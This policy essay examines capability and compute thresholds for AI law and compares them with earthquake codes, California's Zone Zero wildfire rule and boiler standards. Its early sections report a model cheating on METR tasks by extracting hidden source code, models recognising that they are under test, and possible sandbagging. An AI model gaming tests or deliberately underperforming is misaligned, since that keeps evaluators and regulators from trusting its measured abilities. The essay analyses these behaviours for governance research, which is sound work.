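METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

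| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. If a law had imposed duties at 30 hours, the model would have been exempt under METR's standard method and covered under either alternative. Assessors would agree more often if a statute specified how to score cheating, but they could still misjudge the model's capability, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it without cheating. METR also has few tasks at the top of the range. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

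The trend is more reliable than the individual results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 11.3 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. The trend therefore helps a legislature predict when models will reach a tier, but is less useful to a regulator, who has to classify one model at a time.

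Assessors can still agree about a model that is far from a capability threshold. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

A harder case followed in the autumn, when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A legal threshold near a doubling would fall well inside METR's range, so honest assessors could disagree about whether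 a company had crossed it.

Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Lewis (2026) raises a more general objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no true scale, as temperature does, and that every score measures something merely related to it. A legal tier does not need an even scale, because assessors only have to decide which side of a line a model is on, but they do need to measure the right thing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index.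 In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. A legal trigger should therefore name a dangerous task rather than rely on general ability.

### Clearer results in hacking than in biology

Hacking comes closest to meeting the legal standard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about one time in 20, so an honest assessor could not conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked the ability.

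Failure is much weaker evidence than success. A model that breaks in on one attempt in five would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. An attacker can also keep trying, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168. AISI says its results are a lower bound on what the models can do. A court could reasonably accept a success as proof that a duty applies, but should be slower to accept a failure as proof that it doesn't.

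In biology, even a model's success on a test is hard to interpret, because answering questions about viruses is not the same as helping a novice work in a laboratory. Measuring that help directly requires human participants. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. They found no significant difference in the primary outcome. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models on sale when it was published.

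A result like this also doesn't show that AI makes no difference. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI, and the legal tier begins when a model raises that rate 2.5 times, to 12.5%. Researchers would need about 220 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level. Few developers could run such a trial before every release.

With evidence this thin, developers have sometimes put a model in a tier because they could not rule out that it belonged there. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex. A statute could likewise impose a duty whenever a developer cannot rule a capability out. This would partly answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, since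 a developer that hadn't tested properly would owe the duty anyway. Assessors would still disagree about how much evidence is enough to rule a capability out, so the statute or the regulator would have to specify the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. More recently, reviewers of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not estimating how test awareness changed the model's behaviour.

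Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when watched.

The explanation seems to be that the models misidentified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. The researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models. If they are right, a regulator can't correct for test awareness with a fixed margin, because the error depends on the purpose each model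 infers.

That study measured behaviour, but capability tiers depend on ability, which a model could hide by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz raises this possibility after the model's scores fell slightly on some biology tests, though he has no direct evidence of it. Sandbagging can only lower a score, which is another reason to trust successes more than failures.

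### Training compute as a proxy

Training compute avoids most of these arguments, because a developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, point out that compute usually differs so much between models that a developer will know whether a model is over the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and a model uses about 3 × 10^26, two engineers whose estimates differ by 20% will still agree that the model is over it. Arnold and Bernardo also consider compute hard to game, because cutting it generally makes a model less capable.

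Some disputes would remain about what to count, such as whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model used to write its training material. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises this question without settling it.

The bigger problem is that the compute needed for a given capability changes. Epoch thinks GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on post-training could later match the result by spending only $20 million on the first stage and the same amount on post-training. A threshold between the two totals would have covered the older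 model but not an equally capable newer one. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate, and it expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

Steadier gains in efficiency have the same effect. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need a ninth of that in two years:

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely, and the answer is sensitive to them.

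| Efficiency gain a year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |

A threshold of 10^26 would miss a new model with that capability in every row after the first year, and in the last row even the EU's lower threshold would soon miss it. Meanwhile, larger but harmless models will keep crossing the threshold and will be covered by it.

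Other laws have failed in this way. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a 1992 US law that added a royalty to the price of digital audio recorders. Congress expected digital tape to take over, and the law's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the player, while acknowledging that this reading would largely destroy the law.

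### False alarms and misses

Any capability threshold produces two kinds of error. A false alarm imposes duties on a harmless model, and a miss leaves a dangerous one exempt. With a given test, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. The dangerous models average 60 on a test, and the harmless ones average 40. About two-thirds of the scores in each group fall within 10 points of that group's average.

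| Duties begin at a score of | Dangerous models missed, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Share of models with duties that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 45 | 18% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 14 | 37% |
| 60 | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Which of these lines is best depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If a miss does more than about 23 times as much harm, the line at 40 is best, even though four out of five models that trigger duties would be harmless. If a miss does less than about 3.6 times as much harm, the line at 60 is best. For a capability that could help kill thousands of people, the line at 40 seems right as long as the duties are moderate. A ban on release would make each false alarm much more harmful and so justify a higher line.

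People who argue over whether a threshold is too strict are often disagreeing about how bad a missed dangerous model is compared with a false alarm. Better science won't settle that, but it can improve the test. If the scores in each group varied half as much, a threshold of 50 would on average miss 0.2 dangerous models and cause only 2 false alarms.

### Compute first, then tests

When a law uses compute to decide who must test and the test results to decide who has further obligations, each step has its own errors. Arnold and Bernardo call compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommend capability tests to make up for its weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum is less enthusiastic about compute but agrees that it is best used as an initial filter.

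Under this design, false alarms at the first step do fairly little harm, because a harmless model above the compute line only has to take the tests. Misses are more serious, because the tests can't catch a dangerous model that isn't required to take them. Suppose the compute line covers nine of the ten dangerous models in the example, and the test line is at 50. One dangerous model escapes testing, about 1.4 wrongly pass the test, and about 7.6 receive extra safeguards.

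The compute line should therefore be low, and lower than a legislature would choose if crossing it triggered all the duties at once. How low depends on the cost of testing. The tokens for an AISI hacking run are cheap once somebody has built the network, but a biology trial with hundreds of people is expensive, so a law might require quick tests of every model above the line and expensive ones only after a worrying result. The law should also let a regulator order tests of a model below the line, because a specialised or distilled model could be dangerous at any size.

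Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a regulator could correct the false alarms by exempting a model that has gone months after release without adding materially to a particular risk, or one that has fallen out of use. This is reasonable for models with many ordinary users, where harm would probably show. It is riskier for rare catastrophes, because months without an attack are weak evidence of safety, so a developer seeking an exemption in those cases should also have to provide test results.

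### Who may move the line

If the efficiency gain is close to threefold a year, a compute threshold needs regular revision. The final version of California's SB 1047 adjusted only for inflation, according to Arnold and Bernardo. California's current law requires a reassessment every year, while the EU's AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for the Commission to change its threshold, as Maldonado notes.

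Opponents of giving an agency this power worry that surprise changes will disrupt companies' plans, that officials will extend a law far beyond its purpose, and that agencies lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo suggest holding reviews on a fixed timetable to reduce surprises, and giving agencies money and access to experts. To limit overreach, they suggest a clause restricting future updates to, for example, "those models that represent the most advanced models to date" in some field, or those that materially raise a named risk.

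A purpose clause would help a court stop an agency from using a law about catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots. It would do less to stop the agency from choosing a poor number within the law's purpose. A legislature could also limit how much the agency may change the number, perhaps to a factor of three a year in either direction. Companies could then plan ahead, and the agency could keep up with a threefold gain in efficiency in a year, though not a tenfold one. The agency would need the power to designate individual models to deal with sudden jumps.

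The alternative is to reserve every change for the legislature, which is more accountable but may be very slow. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an international example of how long a loophole can last when every party must agree to close it. A 1967 treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that the treaty did not cover, because they entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. The two countries did not agree to ban these missiles until 1979.

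### Blind tests with published error rates

The dispute over whether capability tests are good enough to trigger a legal duty is mostly empirical, and governments could settle much of it with a blind trial. Several independent bodies would each test the same set of models, some with a dangerous ability and some without, and report which ones they judged to have it. The organisers would then publish how often the bodies agreed, how many dangerous models each missed and how many false alarms each raised.

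The organisers would need to know the right answers, so they would have to build some of the models themselves. For instance, they could train a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill into one copy of a model and train it out of another. They could also train some models to hide the skill, to test whether assessors can detect sandbagging. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than one dangerous model in ten, an assessor would have to catch 29 out of 29 dangerous models.

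Assessors also need to be independent of the developer, and current arrangements don't meet that requirement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A law that relied on capability tests would have to give assessors the right to publish their results and error rates, except for details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets.

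The assessors would have to repeat the exercise as models changed, because an error rate measured on this year's models may not hold for next year's. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR's update that month added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A regulator would therefore need a recent error rate each time it used a test to impose a duty.

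## What building codes and hazard zones show

Engineers cannot predict exactly how hard the ground will shake under a given building, but American building codes have tied construction requirements to earthquake hazard for decades. By contrast, California mapped its wildfire hazard, then took almost six years to adopt a rule about the first five feet around a house. California runs both systems, often for the same house, so the quality of its government can't fully explain the difference.

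### How an earthquake hazard becomes a letter

Most American states and cities take their earthquake rules from ASCE 7, a standard the American Society of Civil Engineers revises and publishes every few years. Engineers use it to assign each building a seismic design category from A to F. They start by adjusting the mapped ground motion for the site's soil, since soft ground usually shakes harder. Two-thirds of the result is the design ground motion, expressed as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

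The engineer then puts the building in a risk category, according to what would happen if it failed. A barn is in category I, an ordinary house or office in II, a large school in III, and a hospital with an emergency department in IV. The table shows how the two facts combine for short-period shaking, the rapid kind that damages low, stiff buildings most. The 2016 and 2022 editions use the same figures.

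| Design ground motion | Risk categories I to III | Risk category IV |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.167g | A | A |
| 0.167g to just under 0.33g | B | C |
| 0.33g to just under 0.50g | C | D |
| 0.50g or more | D | D |

Suppose the soil-adjusted ground motion at a site is 0.60g. The design value is:

2/3 × 0.60g = 0.40g

An office on that site is in category C, and a hospital next door is in category D. A second table covers slower shaking, which matters more for tall buildings, and the stricter of the two categories applies. Buildings on sites near the most dangerous faults are in category E or F.

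The letter then limits what the owner may build. In category C, an engineer may rely on an "intermediate" reinforced-concrete frame to resist an earthquake. Category D doesn't allow that frame. The engineer must use a "special" frame, with more closely spaced steel ties that help hold the columns together, or another system the standard accepts for D. The standard already contains these requirements, so nobody has to write new ones after the classification. If the drawings don't meet them, the building department can refuse a permit.

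AI laws rarely combine hazard and consequences in this way. A similar table for AI might combine a model's dangerous abilities with how widely its developer plans to release it. A model with moderate hacking ability might need only basic safeguards while a few vetted testers use it, and much stricter ones if the developer published its weights.

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. An office is in category C if the ground motion for its site is 0.49g, and in category D if it is 0.50g. But the ground motion comes from national maps that neither the owner nor the engineer helped draw, so they have little to gain by arguing about it. An AI developer that runs its own capability tests has far more influence over which tier its model falls into.

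Building codes also have a delay. A new edition of ASCE 7 has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, which can take years. The old edition stays in force until then, so builders still have requirements to follow, though slightly outdated ones.

### California's five-foot rule

Cal Fire, California's firefighting agency, maps zones by how severe a wildfire there is likely to be. Since 2008, new homes in the worst zones have needed fire-resistant roofs and siding, stronger windows, and mesh over their vents (Los Angeles Times, *How Zone Zero, designed to protect California homes from wildfire*, 2025). Owners also have to manage the vegetation around a building. This duty has applied to the first 30 feet since 1965 and to the area from 30 to 100 feet since 2006 (California Board of Forestry and Fire Protection, FAQ, 2026).

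Those older duties mainly slow an approaching fire and keep flames off the walls, but wind can carry burning embers over the cleared ground into mulch or a hedge beside the house. In 2020, the state law AB 3074 called for an ember-resistant zone, called Zone Zero by officials, within five feet of buildings. It required the Board of Forestry to write the rules by 1 January 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
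| September 2020 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs AB 3074 |
| October 2022 | The governor's office reviews a draft that staff expect the board to adopt within months |
| 1 January 2023 | The board misses the first deadline |
| August 2023 | State officials put the rule on hold |
| January 2025 | Fires in Los Angeles destroy some 16,000 homes and kill 31 people |
| 6 February 2025 | Newsom orders a draft within 45 days and a final rule by the end of the year |
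| 31 December 2025 | The board misses the second deadline |
| 19 August 2026 | The board adopts the rule as an emergency regulation |
| 28 August 2026 | The board sends it to the Office of Administrative Law for approval |

The board acted more than three and a half years after its first deadline. California had finished the first three of the seven steps from a hazard to a penalty before the board started. Officials knew the hazard, the law defined the zones, and a map showed which houses were in them. Nearly all of the delay came from the fourth step, writing the duty.

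Even then, the rule did not take effect. California's Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether state agencies have followed the law in making a rule, expected to finish its review on 7 September, according to Szigeti's *Comment Opportunity* (2026). In early December, the California Board of Forestry and Fire Protection's *Defensible Space Zones* page still described the rule as in final review. The office's *Regulations Effective January 1, 2027*, which lists rules filed from September to November 2026, includes three other rules from the board but not this one.

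The board had used a faster procedure than usual. Ordinary state rulemaking takes three months to a year, according to a California Legislature analysis. A 2025 law, AB 1455, therefore let the board adopt emergency rules if the ordinary process would make it miss the deadline at the end of that year. *Government Code section 51182.4*, as reproduced by Public.Law, deems the rules a response to an emergency, so the board did not have to prove that one existed. The procedure cut the final public comment period to five days. The board still missed the deadline by almost eight months, because disagreement about what the rule should require had taken up most of the time.

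### Why the board missed both deadlines

The first deadline was missed largely because of disputes inside the state government, according to a Bloomberg investigation based on the board's documents and republished in Insurance Journal as *While LA Burned, Rules to Protect Homes From Wildfires Were on Hold* (2025). Homeowners' resistance, the usual explanation, matters for the second deadline.

The October 2022 draft allowed lawns, ground cover and small plants within five feet of a house. Insurance lobbyists and the State Fire Marshal's office thought this too lax and complained to the governor's office. But the board's members had made clear that they would not vote for a strip with nothing combustible in it. The California Natural Resources Agency, which oversees the board, worried about the cost to homeowners and put the rule on hold in August 2023. The agency and the governor's office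 then spent most of 2024 looking for money to help homeowners pay.

The legislature's analysis is milder and attributes the delay first to the COVID-19 pandemic and then to lengthy consultations. Both probably slowed the board, but the pandemic can hardly explain a decision to stop work in August 2023.

Residents' opposition grew after Newsom revived the rule. Late in 2025, officials visited Brentwood, a wealthy Los Angeles neighbourhood, and Altadena, where thousands of homes had burned. In the Altadena area, officials said one house had survived because its owner had removed nearby vegetation. Residents pointed to a house across the street that had survived with plenty of plants. The Los Angeles Times also quotes the president of a Brentwood homeowners' association who would rather spend $5,000 strengthening the house than removing well-watered plants.

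The two sides were also far apart on the cost. The board had estimated that the earlier draft would cost homeowners nearly $58 million. That is about $29 for each of the roughly 2 million homes now covered, less than the price of a new gate. KPBS's *California passes the toughest wildfire rules in the U.S. for home landscaping* (2026) reports that the head of a Los Angeles community group said at the August 2026 hearing that the rule would cost "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would mean $10,000 a home. The estimates may cover different work and different numbers of homes, but a credible independent estimate would have helped the board more than another public meeting.

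In December 2025, the board's chair, Terrence O'Brien, said that work on the rule would resume in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *California to Miss Fire Home-Protection Rules Deadline Again* (2025). Insurance Journal's *California Again Delays Wildfire Protection Rules for Homes* (2025) reports that he blamed the delay on continuing disagreement over how strict to be about plants, fences and other combustible material. By July 2026, the board had held nearly 20 workshops and town hall presentations in 15 months.

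The compromise requires owners to keep the first foot clear of plants. In the rest of the strip, they may have lawns and nonwoody plants up to 18 inches tall, except directly under the roofline. They may keep trees if they trim them. Todd Lando, a fire battalion chief in Marin County, told the board that a weaker rule would be harder to enforce, according to Carrier Management. That is plausible, since an inspector can quickly see whether a strip is bare but may need a tape measure to check the height and position of every plant.

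On plants, the final rule looks a lot like the October 2022 draft. The board settled other matters in the meantime, including how to treat fences and when cities may use alternatives. But if it had adopted the 2022 draft and tightened it later, owners would have had some duties years earlier. The insurers' objection that a lax first version would leave communities in danger is weaker than it looks, because communities had no rule while the board worked on a stricter one.

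Missing the first deadline also had no consequences for homeowners or the board, which is common when federal agencies miss deadlines too. The legislature could have banned everything combustible within five feet of a home by default, starting in January 2023, unless the board adopted a different rule. Homeowners who wanted to keep their plants would then have had a reason to press the board to finish.

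### Who must comply, and when

Whether California's five-foot rule applies to a building depends on both the mapped fire hazard and who is responsible for fighting fires there. Best Best & Krieger's *California Board of Forestry Adopts Emergency “Zone 0” Regulations Under AB 3074*, a law firm's guide, explains that the rule covers buildings in moderate, high and very high hazard zones where the state is responsible, but only those in very high zones where local governments are. A house in a moderate zone can therefore be subject to the rule while a house in a high zone inside a city is not. Firefighting responsibility is a proxy for the danger to a house, and like the compute and revenue thresholds in AI laws, it misclassifies some cases.

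Builders of new homes will have to comply first. Owners of existing homes must do a few things immediately, mostly ones that earlier law already required, such as clearing gutters and cutting dead branches. They generally get three years to deal with mulch and most plants, and five to deal with sheds and any wooden gates and fences that touch the house. If the rule took effect on 1 January 2027 and the full five years applied, the last of these duties would begin in January 2032, more than 11 years after Newsom signed the law.

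Even these dates are uncertain. Best Best & Krieger points out that, under the statutes, the duty for new buildings starts only after the board has updated and posted its guidance, and the duty for existing buildings starts three years after that. The firm tells cities to confirm the final dates before calculating any deadlines they plan to enforce.

Enforcement will also start gently. *Update and Technical Clarifications on Zone 0 Draft Regulations* (2026), a July staff memo from the California Board of Forestry and Fire Protection, said that enforcement would emphasize education and help, and that inspectors should credit good-faith progress even if an owner had not finished within five years. This is sensible for a pensioner who cannot afford a new fence, but it means that penalties may not begin when the phase-in officially ends.

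Some cities acted before the state did. Berkeley passed a stricter rule after the Los Angeles fires, and it took effect in January 2026, seven months before the state board voted. In February, the City of San Diego's *State-Mandated ‘Zone Zero’ Requirements Set to Go into Effect* (2026) told residents about requirements for new buildings in very high fire hazard zones and said that requirements for existing properties would follow in 2027. California lets local governments adopt stricter rules than the state's or substitute methods that work about as well. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, took the opposite approach to state AI laws.

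California also got further than any other state. KPBS reports that opponents recently defeated vegetation rules in Oregon and Washington, with some help from online misinformation.

### What the five-foot rule might have saved

Investigators who examined the ruins in Los Angeles concluded that the rule would have reduced the destruction if it had been in place as the law required. One of them, Steve Hawks of the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, said he had no doubt. Insurers fund his institute and had lobbied for a strict rule, but O'Brien agreed with him and added that "we'll never know how much".

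A rough figure is possible. A University of California, Berkeley, study looked at five large California fires from 2017 to 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *State approves 'Zone Zero' fire-safe landscaping rules* (2026) reports that 20% of properties survived where the owner had taken no precautions, 37% where the owner had cleared vegetation from the five-foot zone, and 48% where the owner had also strengthened the house and managed the rest of the yard. Clearing the zone therefore went with a fall in losses from 80% to 63%, or about a fifth. If none of the 16,000 homes lost in Los Angeles had a clear zone, and a rule had made every owner clear one, the same proportion would give:

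16,000 × (1 − 63/80) = 3,400 homes saved

This calculation could be too high. Some of the homes that burned may already have had clear zones, any outside the covered areas would have been exempt, and many owners might have ignored the rule. People who clear their yards may also take other precautions the study did not record. The rule the board finally adopted also allows plants that owners in the study's second group had removed. On the other hand, a house that doesn't catch fire can't pass the fire to its neighbour, so the benefit could be larger when a whole street complies.

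The grace period matters as much as the deadline. If the board had finished on 1 January 2023 and owners of existing homes had one year from then to comply, the duty would have begun a year before the fires. With the three years in the current statutes, it would have begun a year after them. With the five years that the board now allows for fences and sheds, the last duties would have begun in 2028. New homes would have had to comply at once, but they make up only a small part of an established neighbourhood. Some owners would surely have acted early, especially if their insurers had insisted, but a rule finished on time and phased in slowly could still have come too late to change most of the houses that burned.

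### What California's wildfire building code achieved

The evidence is better for rules on how to build the house itself. In *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2021), the economists Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower studied American homes in the path of wildfires. They compared homes of different ages on the same street, which would have faced nearly the same fire.

In the parts of California where the code applied, a home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a drop in risk from roughly 40% to 24%. Survival improved abruptly for homes built just after the state tightened its codes, first in the years following a deadly 1991 fire in Oakland and again in 2008. Baylis and Boomhower found no similar improvement in places without the codes, either in California or in other states. A home was also somewhat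 safer if its close neighbours met the code.

This design addresses a problem with the figures for cleared yards, which is that the owners who choose to clear them are careful people whose houses may survive for other reasons. Builders in a covered zone had to follow the code whether they were careful or not, and a general improvement in building materials would also have shown up in other states. The result is good evidence that a binding duty can achieve something that voluntary precautions had not.

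The code applies only to new homes, and most of California's houses are older, so it reduces losses slowly. If builders replaced 1% of the houses in a zone each year, 10% would meet the code after ten years. If losses were 40% lower in those houses, total losses would fall by only about 4%, leaving aside the benefit to neighbours. Reducing losses faster requires duties on existing homes, such as the five-foot rule, but owners fight these duties hardest.

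### Quick rules for schools and slow deadlines for hospitals

California has sometimes acted very quickly after a disaster. An earthquake struck Long Beach in the early evening of 10 March 1933 and wrecked many schools. The classrooms were empty, but parents could see what would have happened if it had struck a few hours earlier. The governor signed the Field Act a month later, on 10 April, requiring a state office to approve the plans for new public schools and supervise their construction.

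Several things made this easier than Zone Zero. The law covered one kind of building, owned by public school districts rather than private households. The state already had architects who could check the plans. Nobody could seriously defend the old way of building schools. The law also applied mainly to new schools. Existing ones took much longer, and in the 1970s California was still replacing or strengthening schools built before 1933.

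After the Northridge earthquake of January 1994, California's legislature passed a law on existing hospital buildings. It gave hospitals until 2008 to strengthen the buildings most likely to collapse or stop using them for acute care, and until 2030 to ensure that their remaining acute-care buildings could keep working after an earthquake. The legislature later extended the first deadline to 2013 for many hospitals, and to 2020 or beyond for some of them. In 2024, it allowed certain small, rural and district hospitals to seek extensions of up to three years to the 2030 deadline.

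Here the hazard class, the duty and the penalty were all in place. But closing a hospital also causes deaths, and legislators were never likely to close hundreds of hospital buildings at once. Hospitals that doubted the state would enforce the penalty had less reason to spend money early, and each extension gave them more reason to doubt it. Many did rebuild or strengthen their buildings, so the deadlines had some effect despite the extensions.

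The same could happen with a law that requires companies to withdraw a dangerous AI model. If hospitals, banks and government offices already depended on the model, the regulator might well grant an extension. The threat to enforce a requirement is more believable before release, as with a building permit, because nobody depends on the product yet. For models already in use, smaller penalties that grow over time would probably work better than a shutdown order that nobody expects the regulator to enforce.

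### Boiler codes and private standards

The details of a safety rule can come from outside government. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and in 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began insuring them. It inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if one exploded.

In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and a state board wrote detailed rules. Other states began to write different rules, so a manufacturer might have had to build a different boiler for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional body, set up a committee in 1911 to write a single code and issued it in 1915. States and cities then wrote the code into law.

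Private engineers wrote the technical rules, which became compulsory only when governments adopted them. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to support a common code, as AI developers do when they ask Congress for one federal standard in place of many state laws. But Massachusetts regulated boilers first, and its rules protected people there while the engineers worked on a national code. If a federal law had barred states from regulating boilers in 1907, Massachusetts would have had to wait eight years for that code.

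The insurers also had better incentives than the private verifiers in recent AI bills, because a boiler inspector who missed a crack could cost his own employer a large sum. A verification organization under the FRONTIER Act might lose its licence for bad work but would not have to pay for a catastrophe. Requiring developers to carry insurance could restore some of that incentive. It would help most with moderate losses, because no insurer could fully cover an attack that killed thousands of people.

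The boiler code also came after decades of explosions, when engineers already understood a good deal about safety valves and the strength of metal plates and joints. A committee writing an equivalent code for frontier AI would have to leave many of the numbers blank.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

Earthquake hazard changes very slowly. Scientists revise their estimates, but the faults barely change, so a building designed for a site's hazard today will face much the same hazard in 30 years. Wildfire hazard changes faster. In 2025, Cal Fire's new maps added 3.5 million acres to the hazard zones of Southern California and increased the area in the highest zone by 26%. AI changes much faster than either. OpenAI went from treating a model as High in cybersecurity to grading one Critical in about seven months. If a regulator took as long over an AI rule as California took over Zone Zero,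 the models that prompted the rule would be long out of date by the time it was issued.

Buildings also stay in one place, where inspectors can find them, whereas a developer can run the same AI model in several countries or publish its weights for anyone to copy. A local rule can reduce the fire risk from a town's wooden fences, but it can do much less to protect the town from a hacker using a model downloaded elsewhere.

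AI is easier to regulate than housing in one respect, because new models replace old ones quickly. A house may stand for a century, so a code that applies only to new houses takes generations to cover all houses. AI companies replace their main models within months, and most customers move to the new ones. A duty that applied only to new models could therefore cover most commercial use within a year or two, without the long phase-in that homeowners needed. Models with published weights are the exception, because people can keep using old versions for as long as they like.

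The five-foot rule and frontier AI duties also impose costs on different people. The five-foot rule affects about 2 million homes, and many of their owners vote, attend meetings and can't easily afford the work. The most expensive frontier AI duties would fall on a handful of companies with billions of dollars to spend. These companies can lobby more skilfully than a homeowners' association, but a regulator would not need to spend a year looking for money to help them comply.

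AI developers create the hazard that the law would classify, and they may profit from a low classification, whereas a homeowner does not cause earthquakes and cannot hide a fault line. An AI regulator therefore needs information-gathering powers that a building department seldom needs.

The largest difference between these fields and AI regulation is the data. Engineers have shaken full-size buildings on test platforms and examined thousands of real failures. The Berkeley researchers had records of 47,000 structures that wildfires had damaged or destroyed. AI regulators have no comparable record. But better data might not have sped up the five-foot rule much. Fire officials, insurers and scientists broadly agreed that clearing the zone would save homes, yet the board still spent years on how many plants to allow and who should pay.

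## Why regulators miss rulemaking deadlines, and what has made them act

Like California's Board of Forestry, federal agencies usually lose nothing by missing a deadline. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted more than 1,400 deadlines that federal agencies missed between 1995 and 2014. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell 2008) found that Congress had set deadlines for only about 8% of rulemakings.

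### How long rules take

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, took an average of seven years and nine months to issue a significant standard between 1981 and 2010. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), timed all 58 of these standards, counting from OSHA's first public sign that it was working on each one. On average, about four and a half years passed before OSHA published a proposal. The slowest standard, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

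The true average is probably longer, because GAO timed only the standards that OSHA finished. OSHA began working on a silica dust standard in 1997, had not finished it when GAO reported, and issued the final rule in 2016.

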